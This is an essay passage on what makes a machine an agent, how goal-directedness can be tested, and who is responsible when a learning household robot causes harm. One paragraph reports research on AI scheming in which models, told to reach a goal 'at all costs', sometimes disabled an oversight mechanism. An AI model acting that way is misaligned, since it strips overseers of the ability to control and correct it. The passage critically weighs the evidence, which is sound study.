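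Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that agents differ from instruments in their capacity to respond to norms. A norm such as "do not assert things without evidence" applies even in situations that no list of rules covers. Sarma thinks that an agent must be able to treat some boundaries as absolute, so that no benefit can outweigh them, and to stop when it is about to cross one. The alarm that stops it can't come from further reasoning, because a faulty system might reason badly about its own faults. Sarma contrasts an autopilot with a human pilot in a storm. When sensor readings contradict each other, the autopilot goes on calculating the best course, while the pilot recognises that it is wrong to continue on such readings.

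According to Sarma, language models trained with human feedback can never meet these conditions. People rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings as a single score, and training pushes the first model towards high-scoring answers. Because everything counts towards one score, the system will give up accuracy worth 100 points for user satisfaction worth 101. Sarma argues that refusals learned this way are only strong preferences, and takes their failure under cleverly worded prompts as a sign of this. The argument is meant to apply to any system completely determined by an optimisation process, however capable. To those who appeal to Dennett, Sarma replies that the intentional stance is justified only where it picks out a real pattern, and that the real pattern in these models is the pursuit of reward.

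The best response uses Sarma's own account of people. Natural selection optimised human beings for reproduction, but Sarma does not conclude that people only ever pursue reproduction. Selection produced mechanisms that now work in their own way, and some of them can override an impulse. The same distinction applies to a language model. When it answers a question, it normally uses the weights that training produced, not the score derived from people's rankings. Whether those weights include something that works like an absolute boundary depends on the trained network, and cannot be inferred from the form of the training. Failures under pressure do not settle the question either, since people under pressure also do things they consider forbidden, and Sarma describes this as failing to use a capacity they have.

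Sarma leaves more room for other designs. If a robot combined a language model with a separate mechanism that could interrupt it, the details would determine whether the mechanism met the conditions. However, Sarma maintains that outside observation can establish only the absence of such a mechanism. This is hard to reconcile with defining the mechanism by what triggers it and what it interrupts, since an engineer with the robot's complete plans could check both.

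Some biological accounts tie agency to how a system maintains itself. *A Matter of Time* (Amahury J., 2026) defines autonomy as the ability to rebuild, from within, the constraints that make the system what it is. A living cell does this when it repairs its own membrane. Agency also requires the system to adjust how it interacts with its environment in anticipation of what will happen. The mug robot is not autonomous in this sense, because its motors wear out and somebody else replaces them. The paper proposes its framework as a testable theory that states the scale at which it describes a system. The framework applies to artificial systems as well as living ones, so a robot that rebuilt its own working parts would not be ruled out merely for being a robot.

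### A robot with nothing hidden

Suppose engineers understand a robot completely, including its code, every stored number and why it responds as it does to each correction. The table shows what the robot would still need to count as an agent under each account, and how well the original mug robot meets those requirements.

| Account | What a fully understood robot would need | Is the mug robot an agent? |
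|---|---|---|
| Abel and colleagues | To meet all four conditions in a stated frame | In some frames |
| Dennett | Behaviour that beliefs and goals predict usefully and in quantity | At most a very simple one |
| List | To be clearly better explained by its goals and choices than without them | No |
| Ohmura and colleagues | A higher-level law of its own that changes what the lower level works towards | No, at their highest grade |
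| Amahury J. | To rebuild what keeps it going and to act in anticipation | No |
| Sarma | Absolute boundaries, and an alarm that can stop it from crossing them | No |
| *AI Narrative Breakdown* | Intentions of its own and conscious decisions | No |

On most accounts, the mug robot is not an agent, whether or not the programmer has read its code. It has no goals it could give up and cannot repair itself, and this was already true when only the owner was watching. Floridi and Sanders count it as an agent at the owner's level because their criteria are much less demanding. So the owner and the programmer may disagree partly about what the word "agent" requires, which neither can settle by looking inside the robot.

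For a more capable robot, List's condition is the most useful of these, as long as "better explained" means better for someone who knows the mechanism. Suppose the robot's engineers can follow every step of its calculations, but the steps explain only one movement at a time, while "it is trying to keep the kitchen the way the owner likes it" explains what it does with mugs, plates and a blocked cupboard door. The engineers then have good evidence that it is an agent, even though they know how it works. If the calculations instead turn out to be two short instructions and a column of scores, discovering this doesn't make the robot any less of an agent than it was before.

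## What test could separate actual agency from its appearance?

Whether goals explain a robot's behaviour better than its mechanism does is partly a matter of judgement, and several research groups have tried to replace that judgement with a test. Such a test has to tell apart three versions of the mug robot: the scripted one with the timer set for Thursday, the remotely controlled one with the secret technician, and the learning one with its two scores. All three behave identically all week, so a tester has to change something or look inside.

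### Changing what an action does

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose that agents are systems that would change their policy, or rule for choosing actions, if their actions affected the world differently. They start from Dennett's idea that an agent acts for reasons, meaning that it acts because of what it expects the action to bring about. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

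Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. The mouse can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it gets where it meant to go only 75% of the time and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

against 0.30 if it tries to go left. Now suppose an experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips 75% of the time, and lets it practise until it has found this out. Trying to go right now gives it a chance of 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30, and trying to go left gives it 0.70. A mouse that is after the cheese will start going left, whereas a clockwork mouse that always goes right will carry on.

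To run the test, the experimenter lists the variables (the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese) and the mechanism behind each one (the mouse's policy, the slipperiness of the ice and the rule for placing the cheese). The experimenter then changes either the ice or the cheese rule, holds the other fixed, and records whether the mouse's policy changes. Further experiments can show what the mouse's goal is. If its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adjusting its policy to the ice, which suggests that position matters to it only as a means to the cheese.

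An experimenter could test a thermostat by rewiring its heater to cool the room. The thermostat would still turn the heater on whenever the room was cold, so it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They make the same distinction in reinforcement learning, where the training process is an agent but the trained policy generally is not, because nothing updates it any more. A frozen language model might be an exception, since it can change what it does when told that an action now has a different effect.

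The learning robot passes this test. If the owner wants mugs over the sink again after Thursday, the robot goes back to putting them there after one correction. The scripted robot keeps using the kettle cupboard however often the owner moves the mug. Reading the code would not change either result, as in the comparison with a copy that cannot learn.

### What the tester leaves out

The result depends on which variables the tester lists. In an example from Kenton and colleagues, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a workshop builds it, and the thermometer's readings are either correct or not. If the tester lists the blueprint, the thermometer and the correctness of the readings, the method classifies the blueprint as a decision and correct readings as its goal. If the tester leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, because a different temperature scale would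 have led to a different thermometer. If the tester leaves out the readings instead, the thermometer becomes the goal. Kenton and colleagues find all three results reasonable and call the choice of variables a frame.

The mug robot behaves like the thermometer. If the tester lists only the cupboard and the owner's response, the choice of cupboard is the decision. If the tester adds the scores, they become the decision, because they adjust to the owner while the rule "use the cupboard with the highest score" never changes. The choice of cupboard then follows from the scores. Adding the scores has a smaller effect than counting MENACE's beads, which removes the agent in Floridi and Sanders's account. The robot still counts as an agent, and the tester can see more exactly which part of it adapts.

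*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with *Discovering Agents*, makes a more serious criticism, that the earlier paper never defines what makes something a mechanism and not an ordinary variable. One can draw the same facts about a mouse and its cheese with or without separate mechanisms, and the method finds an agent only in the drawing that has them. This is close to the problem with MENACE, where the verdict depended on whether the bead counts belonged to the rule or to the state.

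Kenton and colleagues offer a practical way to distinguish mechanisms from ordinary variables. If the mouse plays many rounds, the experimenter changes a mechanism by changing something in every round, for long enough that the mouse can adjust, whereas an ordinary variable changes in a single round. For the mug robot, where the owner wants the mugs is a mechanism, while one mistaken correction is a change to an ordinary variable. The distinction is clear enough to use, although somebody still has to decide what counts as a round.

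### Goals against reflexes

Testers cannot always change a system's surroundings. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, ask only for a record of its inputs and outputs, and compare two ways of explaining that record. A device explanation states which output follows which input. An agent explanation names a goal and expects the system to take the best action for reaching it, apart from occasional mistakes. If both kinds of explanation are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

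P(agent | record) = *M*<sub>g</sub> ÷ (*M*<sub>g</sub> + *M*<sub>d</sub>),

where *M*<sub>g</sub> is the probability of the record according to a weighted average of the agent explanations, and *M*<sub>d</sub> is the same for the device explanations.

They tried this on a triangle that moved around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent explanations covered four goals, one for each balloon. The device explanations used only the triangle's last move and whatever was in front of it. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent explanations made its path about 940 times as probable as the device explanations did, so the probability that it was an agent was 99.9%. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanations made its path hundreds of millions of times as probable as the agent explanations did. The triangle could be inefficient and still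 count as an agent, as it did when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon although 36 would have been enough.

One path followed the walls. A simple rule about turning at walls explains this path better than saying that the triangle wanted to avoid them, and Orseau and colleagues write that the system then "seems to lose its agency aspect". The reason differs from the one in the case of MENACE's manual, because the short rule fits the triangle's behaviour better than any of the four goals does, whether or not anybody has looked at its code.

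The result can still depend on which explanations the tester allows. In another run, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon, then turned back and went to the green one. Orseau and colleagues scored each explanation by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the path, so lower scores are better. The device explanations scored 64.5. Agent explanations did much better, at 30.3, when they allowed the goal to change, but worse, at 92.1, when they didn't. The mug robot's owner also changes their mind, so a tester who assumed a single fixed goal could easily mistake the learning robot for a device.

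Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence, and call their definition relative and the probability subjective. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) criticises them for testing only small grids, and offers a method for more complex environments that also examines a policy's internal workings. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) argues that one can generally interpret a system as an agent in many different ways, so it may be impossible even in principle to sort systems into agents and non-agents by their behaviour.

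Kenton and colleagues add that a record contains only what a system did, so the rock in the pipe has a perfect record. They also point out that attributing a goal to a system with very few possible behaviours can hardly simplify its description. In its first week, for example, the mug robot made four choices between two cupboards, which could turn out in only 16 ways. Even an explanation that predicted every choice with certainty would make those choices only 16 times as probable as coin tosses would.

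### Scoring a goal by its predictions

MacDermott and colleagues measure how much better a goal predicts a system's choices than random guessing does. For a single choice between *n* options, their formula amounts to

score = (average log probability of the actual choices under the best goal-based prediction) − log(1/*n*).

Suppose a mouse can see which side the cheese is on and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best goal-based prediction assigns a probability of 0.8 to the mouse going towards the cheese, so the average log probability of its choices is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives ln ½ = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores zero. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores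 0.69, because its choices are just as predictable from the cheese's location.

A system scores higher for succeeding at a difficult goal than at an easy one. In a grid with a cliff along one edge, an optimal program scored 37.8 when a single square counted as the goal, but 18.9 when the goal extended four squares along two edges. MacDermott and colleagues explain that success is weaker evidence that a system is aiming at anything when many policies would succeed.

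This measure also depends on the choice of variables. If the tester treats a machine's own movements as the outcome it might be pursuing, any machine that always responds to the same situation in the same way gets the maximum score. A factory arm, for example, would count as having the goal of moving exactly as it does. For the same reason, MacDermott and colleagues think it would not be very informative to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces. A machine can also score low because the tester did not measure what it was pursuing. They therefore treat the score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides, and warn that a machine may have goals even when the test finds no evidence of them.

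### Looking at how a system processes information

Kagan and colleagues, who think behaviour is a poor guide to agency, propose a test of how a system works. Leaving out random noise, they write a Class II system as

*R* = *T*[*I*],

where *I* is the input, *R* is the response and *T* is a fixed operation that may involve memory. In a Class III system, the operation itself changes:

*R*<sub>t</sub> = *T*<sub>t</sub>[*I*<sub>t</sub>] and *T*<sub>t+1</sub> = *G*(*T*<sub>t</sub>, *R*<sub>t</sub>).

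Kagan and colleagues hold that only Class III systems, in which each response can alter how the system handles the next input, can be agents. This would exclude decision trees, simple reflexes and even the most elaborate Rube Goldberg machine, which are all Class I. It might also exclude some human behaviour. People with one form of blindsight, which results from brain damage, can respond to things they are not aware of seeing, and Kagan and colleagues suggest that this may be Class II processing.

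The test is to feed a system a repeating signal and check whether the relation between input and response drifts. Kagan and colleagues simulated a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltage or current it has previously received. In a plot of current against voltage, an ordinary memristor traced the same loop repeatedly, which shows memory without adaptation. A modified version, which adjusted its own sensitivity, traced a loop that gradually shifted. This shift puts the modified version in Class III, although hardly anyone would call it an agent.

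Anyone with the right equipment could measure the shift in the loop, but the class still depends on what counts as a state, as it did for MENACE. Fixed equations also govern the modified memristor's sensitivity, so counting that sensitivity as a state would put both devices in Class II. Language models with frozen weights belong to Class II if the context is a state, but arguably to Class III under Dherin and colleagues' equivalent description, in which the context changes the weights.

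### Reading the scores as beliefs

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes a different way to examine a system's internal states. (A POMDP is a mathematical description of a task in which the actor can't observe everything that matters.) The tester picks a task with a hidden fact, then checks whether the system's internal states change as beliefs about that fact should under Bayes' rule, and whether the system always takes the best action given those beliefs.

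The learning robot comes close to passing. The hidden fact in its case is which cupboard the owner prefers. Suppose the owner moves 90% of the mugs that are in the wrong cupboard and, by mistake, 10% of those in the right one. Each correction should then multiply the odds in favour of the other cupboard by nine. If we read the starting scores, five and zero, as odds of 1 to 243 that the owner prefers the kettle cupboard, the three corrections should change the odds to 1 to 27, then 1 to 3, then 3 to 1. A perfectly rational robot with these beliefs would switch cupboards on Thursday, as this one does.

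The robot's scores stop matching the odds on Thursday evening, when the owner leaves the mug by the kettle. That is also evidence and should raise the odds from 3:1 to 27:1, but the scores change only after a correction. The robot therefore fails the test on this interpretation, though it might pass on another, since the tester chooses the hidden fact and what the evidence means. Only someone who can see the scores can run this test.

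### Measuring goals in language models

A language model that fails at a task may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines goal-directedness as a model's willingness to use its abilities towards a given goal. Suppose tests of the separate steps suggest that a robot could put away eight mugs out of ten, but it puts away only five when given the whole job. The shortfall would count against its goal-directedness. A clumsier robot that could put away only five, and did, would be fully goal-directed. On four tasks, most of the models tested from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI were not fully goal-directed.

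Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examined both behaviour and internal states. They had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B move one step at a time towards a goal square through grids written out as text. They used five grid sizes and six wall densities, with ten random grids for each combination and ten attempts at each grid. The model chose good moves less often as the grids became larger and more obstructed. But rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping its start and goal, did not significantly change the model's performance, as one would expect if it was responding to the task and not to the look of particular grids.

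They then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key and reached the goal in every run. Without the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up this key in 67.3% of runs and reached the goal in 71.4%, compared with 75.5% in an identical grid without a key. These results fit both the view that the model had a second goal of collecting keys and the view that it had a habit of treating keys as useful.

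Arghal and colleagues examined the model using probes, which decode particular information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal, as well as plans several moves long. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. After the model had reasoned about the problem, its internal activity contained less information about the general layout and more about the next move.

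A map of this kind helps to distinguish aimless movement from a mistake about where the goal is. A model that heads the wrong way because its map has the goal in the wrong place may still be pursuing the goal, though its behaviour alone would look aimless. But decoding a map doesn't prove that the model uses it to choose its moves. A stronger test would alter the map inside the model and check whether the moves changed to match. The result would still depend on which goal and which kinds of information the researchers chose to look for.

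### Washoe, Nim and the simpler explanation

People who hope for a particular answer can misread even good measures. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with earlier attempts to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Observers took examples like this as evidence that apes could combine words to make new meanings, but they rarely asked how often impressive combinations would occur by chance.

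The psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. The recordings showed that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it. Crowds had made a similar mistake in the early twentieth century about Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's breathing. Nim's best-known "sentence" was 16 signs long and was mostly a repeated request for an orange. Terrace suggested that the chimpanzees had merely learned that making lots of signs brought food or tickles sooner.

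Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in studies of scheming, which they think rely too much on anecdotes and too rarely include proper controls. In one experiment they describe, researchers told models to achieve their goal "at all costs" and then let them find out that their developers wanted something else. The models sometimes acted unethically to reach the goal, for example by disabling an oversight mechanism. This is good evidence that models can do such things, but weaker evidence that they tend to do them without such forceful instructions. Summerfield and colleagues think the methods used up to 2025 cannot support strong claims either way, and they want better ones because they take the risk of scheming seriously.

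The simpler explanation for the mug robot's behavior is that it runs on a timer, and the control is a week in which nobody moves the mugs. Arghal and colleagues used a grid without a key as the same kind of control, to measure how often the model failed when there was nothing to distract it.

### Three robots after the first week

All the behavioural tests give the three robots identical results when applied to the first week's record alone. MacDermott and colleagues' measure, with the owner's wishes as the goal, gives each robot a score of 0.13 per mug. Even that score is misleading. It is above zero only because the robots put three mugs out of four in the wrong cupboard, and the measure treats consistent failure like consistent success.

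A longer trial is more informative. Suppose the owner tosses a coin every month to decide which cupboard to prefer, and the tester keeps records for several years. If the learning robot puts 90% of the mugs in the preferred cupboard, its score is 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 + ln 2 = 0.37. The remotely controlled robot gets the same score if the technician is equally careful. The scripted robot, which has used the kettle cupboard since its first Thursday, matches the owner's preference about half the time and scores zero.

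| Test | Scripted robot | Remotely controlled robot | Learning robot | What can change the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change what the owner wants | Fails | Passes with the technician, fails without | Passes | Which variables the tester lists |
| Score years of changing wishes | 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 | Which outcome counts as the goal |
| Find its information-processing class | II | III with the technician, I without | III, or II if the scores are a state | What counts as part of the rule |
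| Look for beliefs about the owner | None | Only in the technician | Partial match, until Thursday evening | Which hidden fact the tester picks |

No amount of behaviour will distinguish the learning robot from one controlled by a sufficiently careful technician. The causal test can, but only if the tester includes the technician's commands among the variables. The tester could then replay last week's commands, which only the remotely controlled robot receives, while the owner asks for a different cupboard. That robot would repeat last week's movements, which shows that the choices came from the technician.

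Shared control is a harder case. When Kenton and colleagues tried their method on a person and a robot that both make decisions in pursuit of the same outcome, it wrongly attributed all the decisions to one agent. They hope to correct this, but until they do, the method could give the wrong answer about a household robot whose operator picks the cupboard while the robot works out how to reach it.

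Even a simple system can pass the causal test. The learning robot does so with two instructions and a pair of scores. Miehling and colleagues build on Kenton and colleagues' definition but also require a system to represent how its actions lead to outcomes. They sort these representations into three grades. The lowest consists of correlations, and they place language models there. The middle grade, which includes self-driving cars, covers the effects of acting. The highest, which includes people, adds the ability to imagine what would have happened otherwise. The learning robot would be in the lowest grade at best, because its scores reflect which cupboard the owner has preferred but not what happens to a mug.

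An owner could run a simple version of the causal test at home by asking the robot to put the mugs back over the sink and correcting it a few times. The owner would then repeat the test with the internet connection switched off. The scripted robot would ignore the corrections. The remotely controlled robot would respond to them at first, but stop working without the connection. Only the learning robot would pass both times. But a robot whose language model runs in a data centre would also stop working offline, even if nobody was steering it. To tell that robot from one with a hidden technician, the owner would need the company's logs.

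## Who answers for a machine that is an agent only to its users?

What chose the cupboard matters most when the choice does harm. Suppose the learning robot also puts away medicine, and scores places for it the same way it scores cupboards for mugs. On three evenings in a row, a guest with a sore shoulder finds the painkillers in a high cupboard and moves them to a low drawer. On the fourth evening, after the guest has gone home, the robot puts them in the drawer, where a visiting child finds them and swallows several.

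The owner would say that the robot had learned a dangerous habit, while the programmer would say that it had followed the same two instructions as always, which count every correction equally, whoever makes it. Floridi and Sanders separate the source of a harm from whoever deserves blame for it. On their view, even if the robot is an agent only on the owner's description, the choice of level does not decide whether the robot or somebody else should answer for the harm.

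### H and W

*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* introduces two carers, H and W, whom we watch through a security camera. Both record data about a patient in a hospital bed, make flexible decisions that change the room's temperature, and revise their procedures after treatments succeed or fail. They are therefore interactive, autonomous and adaptable. H kills a patient and W cures one. One is a human and the other is a machine, and the reader has to say which is which.

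Floridi and Sanders define a moral agent as an agent that can cause moral good or evil. H and W both qualify, so they argue that anyone who cannot tell the two apart should accept that some machines are moral agents.

The challenge is weaker than it looks, because two things can look alike on camera when the camera misses the difference between them. The robot that learned and the robot with the timer looked alike for a whole week. Floridi and Sanders therefore consider what a critic might add to the description to separate H from W. Goals and freedom would not separate them, since both could have goals and both could have acted differently if they had chosen differently. Intentions might, but nobody can observe another person's intentions directly either. The only objection they think has real force is that it would be ridiculous to praise or blame a machine.

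They accept this, and reply that morality involves more than praise and blame. In their terms, an agent is accountable for a morally good or bad outcome if it is the source of that outcome. It is also responsible if it had the right kind of intentions. A search-and-rescue dog can be accountable for saving a life, even though it is only playing a game. Oedipus, who killed his father and married his mother while trying to avoid both, was accountable but not responsible.

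At the owner's level of description, the robot is accountable for moving the painkillers, but nobody should scold it. Floridi and Sanders suggest dealing with harmful software directly, by modifying it, disconnecting it or, in the worst case, deleting it without a backup. Antivirus programs already treat infected files similarly.

"Accountable" has an unusual meaning here. In ordinary English, accountable people have to explain what they did and put it right, and the robot can do neither. A machine also doesn't need to be an agent for somebody to modify it, so the owner can reset the robot's scores whether or not it is one. Floridi and Sanders themselves compare re-engineering a harmful machine to building higher banks along a river that might flood, and nobody thinks the river is an agent. The choice of level therefore affects whether the robot counts as the source of the harm, but it does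 not determine what the owner should do about the robot or who should pay for the child's treatment.

### Who sets the standard?

Floridi and Sanders also propose a way to judge whether a machine is morally good. One first chooses a threshold function, *T*, which turns the values of the observables into a single number, and then a tolerance, τ. The machine is good at that level if

*T*(observables) ≤ τ

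at all times, and evil if it ever exceeds the tolerance. For an email filter, *T* could be the percentage of messages that it sorts wrongly. A filter that makes 12 mistakes in 1,000 messages has a score of 1.2%, so it is good if the tolerance is 2% and evil if the tolerance is 1%.

They even apply this to MENACE. If a company sold a computer game with MENACE as the hidden opponent, customers would lose interest if they could keep beating it. The threshold would be the number of practice games MENACE needs before it stops losing. By this standard, the version Michie trained against random play would be evil because it never became faultless, though "evil" seems too strong a word for a disappointing product.

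Luthra (2018) points out in *How do we Develop Ethically Aware AI?* that the function gets harder to define as the level includes more observables. The example is Jamie, an imaginary kitchen robot that feeds the children their pet cat. Jamie's function would have to cover cooking, cleaning, following requests and not harming pets, and someone would have to decide how to weigh a clean kitchen against a pet's safety.

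Floridi and Sanders say that people use ethical judgement to choose the tolerance. Somebody therefore has to answer for that choice, even when the machine is the source of the harm. A manufacturer that set a tolerance letting its robot leave medicine within a child's reach once a year would have made a moral decision of its own, and the robot could stay within that tolerance and still poison a child.

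### Machines that rewrite their own tables

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *The ethics of designing artificial agents*, also use levels of description, but they conclude that designers remain responsible. They call the user's level of abstraction LoA1 and the designer's LoA2. They imagine a table that controls what an artificial agent does, and compare unmodifiable, modifiable and fully modifiable versions of it.

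These labels can confuse readers of both papers. Floridi and Sanders use LoA1 for a crude description that fits an earthquake as well as a person, and LoA2 for the description of H and W, which adds the three criteria. Their LoA2 is a view from the outside, so it is closer to what Grodzinsky and colleagues call LoA1.

A machine with an unmodifiable table may look like a moral agent to its users, but a designer who can see the table can tell the machine from a human being. Grodzinsky and colleagues conclude that the machine is not a moral agent and that its designer bears full responsibility for what it does. The robot with the timer is a simple example, because whoever set the timer had already decided where Thursday's mug would go.

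A machine with a fully modifiable table could change everything that controls it. Grodzinsky and colleagues suppose that it could also have "learning*" and "intentionality*", with asterisks that presumably separate these abilities from the human ones. Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, quote a passage in which Grodzinsky and colleagues accept that the designer's original intentions may eventually no longer be visible at any level of description, and that such a machine seems to meet Floridi and Sanders's conditions for moral agency. But they argue that the designer is still responsible, because how the machine changes depends heavily on how far the designer constrained it.

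The robot that moved the painkillers falls between these extremes because its scores change but its two instructions do not. The guest corrected the robot, but the designer wrote the rule that a guest's correction counts as much as the owner's. The designer could also have made the robot ask the owner before moving any medicine to a lower place. Grodzinsky and colleagues' conclusion seems right for this robot.

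Their argument is less convincing for a machine that can rewrite itself completely. Parents have a large influence on how their children develop, but we do not hold them strongly responsible for what those children do as adults. A better reason to hold designers responsible is that they can choose a machine's starting point in detail, test copies of it and decide not to release it. This reason applies more to the decision to build and sell the machine than to each thing it later does. By the same reasoning, a designer who tested a self-modifying robot for years and limited what it could touch would be less to blame for an accident than one who did neither, even if both had the same influence on how their robots changed.

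### What could the designer have known?

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias argues that the makers and operators of learning machines cannot, in principle, predict what the machines will do, so it is unfair to hold the makers and operators responsible. Society would have to stop using such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible for what they do. In *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, Courtenage (2023) argues that the machines are not responsible either, because although they may choose their actions, their designers determined in advance the beliefs and desires behind those choices. If Matthias and Courtenage are both right, nobody is responsible for the painkillers.

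Both arguments could apply to one machine if its designers fixed its aims but could not predict its behaviour. But the designers would then be responsible at least for the aims, and probably for more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, most accounts of responsibility require that a person has a causal connection to the outcome, can know and consider the possible consequences, and acts freely. Only the second condition is in doubt for designers who could not predict their robot's behaviour.

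The designer could not have predicted this guest or this drawer, but anyone who had read the two instructions could have predicted that the robot would learn from whoever corrected it. Similarly, someone who knows MENACE's manual may not be able to predict its next move, but does know that it will never play on an occupied square. Blame does not usually require a more exact prediction than this. A caterer who leaves chicken in the sun is to blame for the food poisoning, even without knowing which guests will fall ill.

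What designers ought to foresee also changes with experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a programmer who released an experimental "worm", a program that copies itself, which spread over the internet much faster than expected. Few people then knew how worms behaved, so it was debatable whether the programmer had been negligent. Nobody would accept ignorance as an excuse today. Similarly, if a household robot has already moved medicine into a child's reach, a manufacturer whose robot later does the same can't claim that this was unforeseeable.

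Responsibility is often hard to assign because too many people contributed. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, which contributed to the deaths of three of them. The causes included software errors, inadequate testing, a badly designed interface and exaggerated claims about the machine's reliability. One operator had grown used to ignoring cryptic error messages, since most had nothing to do with patients' safety. It is hard to blame any single person, but that does not mean nobody was to blame. The Therac-25 did not learn from experience, so this difficulty can arise even when the machine does not look like an agent.

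### Does the word "agent" hide the people behind the machine?

In *Computer systems*, Johnson accepts that computers belong in moral discussion, since they can harm people and their designers build purposes into them. But Johnson denies that computers are moral agents, because they lack mental states and, in particular, intentions to act that come from freedom. On this view, levels of description that separate a machine's behaviour from the people who design and use it are irrelevant to moral agency.

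Johnson and Miller developed this criticism in a 2008 paper that Luthra summarises. They fear that calling machines moral agents will distract people from the humans who make and use them. They also think we still have a choice about the word, because the meaning of a new technology takes time to settle. Early builders of electronic synthesizers, for example, disagreed about whether to include a keyboard. Bob Moog included one, while Don Buchla preferred touch pads and other controls that did not tie players to the 12-note scale. Johnson and Miller argue that the term "artificial agent" is also unsettled, and that we should avoid it so that we keep connecting machines to the humans behind them.

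An investigation of the accident with the painkillers shows why they are worried.

| Level | What an investigator would find | Where this leads |
|---|---|---|
| User's | The robot changed where it puts painkillers after three corrections | To the robot, the guest and the owner |
| Architecture | The robot's own computer was in control, and nobody was steering it | Away from a remote operator |
| Developer's | Every correction counts equally, whoever makes it and whatever the object | To the people who wrote and tested the instructions |

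An investigator who stopped at the user's level would never find the designers, because nothing they did is among the observables.

Luthra replies that treating machines as agents makes it easier to work out how responsible humans are for developing them. This seems right as long as the investigation continues to the people who developed the machine. Before anyone can blame the designers, somebody has to establish that the robot's learning, not the owner's forgetfulness, put the painkillers in the drawer. Air accident investigators likewise identify the part that failed before they ask who made it, and this does not excuse the maker.

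But Floridi and Sanders think the search for a responsible person can sometimes end. Since the source of a harm may not be a person, they count it as an advantage of their view that "we can stop the regress of looking for the responsible individual". Johnson and Miller are right to object. Using a machine's accountability as a reason to stop looking for responsible people would hide them, although separating accountability from responsibility does not.

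In later work, Floridi discusses harms that result from many individually harmless actions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he proposes starting from the harm to the victim and holding responsible everyone who helped cause it, whatever they intended, so that they change their behaviour. This suits the painkiller case quite well, because it directs attention to the designer, the owner and the guest as well as the robot. It works less well for assigning blame, since the guest only wanted to reach the painkillers.

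Behdadi and Munthe think philosophers should ask how far machines ought to take part in practices such as holding one another responsible, rather than whether machines meet the conditions for moral agency. In the painkiller case, this would mean asking who can prevent the next accident and who owes the child's family an explanation, questions that can be answered without deciding whether the robot is an agent.

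### Whom do people blame?

Experiments suggest that making a robot more autonomous can lead people to blame other people less. In *Who Should I Blame?* (2006), Kim and Hinds varied how autonomous a robot was and whether it explained its behaviour. When the robot was more autonomous, participants gave it more of the credit and blame, and themselves and one another less. When it explained itself, they blamed the other participants less, but did not blame the robot any less.

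In *Do People Hold a Humanoid Robot Morally Accountable for the Harm It Causes?* (2012), Kahn and colleagues had 40 students each spend 15 minutes with a robot called Robovie. At the end, Robovie misjudged how well the student had done in a game, which cost the student a $20 prize. In interviews afterwards, 65% held Robovie morally accountable to some degree. They held it less accountable than they would a human but more accountable than a vending machine.

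The researchers had planned Robovie's mistake, so the students who blamed the robot left out the people who had arranged for them to lose. This supports Johnson and Miller's worry about where people's attention goes. It does not show that the robot deserved any blame, and a short game with a small prize may be a poor guide to how people react to a serious injury.

Before anything has gone wrong, people can also overestimate a machine and so fail to do what they are responsible for. In 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking military aircraft and shot it down, killing all 290 passengers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two nearby warships had identified the aircraft correctly but did not dispute the *Vincennes*'s identification. Their captains assumed that the cruiser's sophisticated defence system, Aegis, had given its crew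 information that the other ships lacked. One officer recalled that they used to call the ship "Robocruiser".

### What a disclosure rule tells the user

Some laws now require companies to tell people when they are dealing with a machine. California's Senate Bill 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires a company to give clear notice that its companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. If the company knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also repeat this at least every three hours during a conversation.

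The notice gives the user one fact from the architecture level, that no person is writing the replies. It does not explain how the chatbot works, whether it learns from the user or who decided what it should do. The companion builders Feng and colleagues interviewed would have learned nothing from it.
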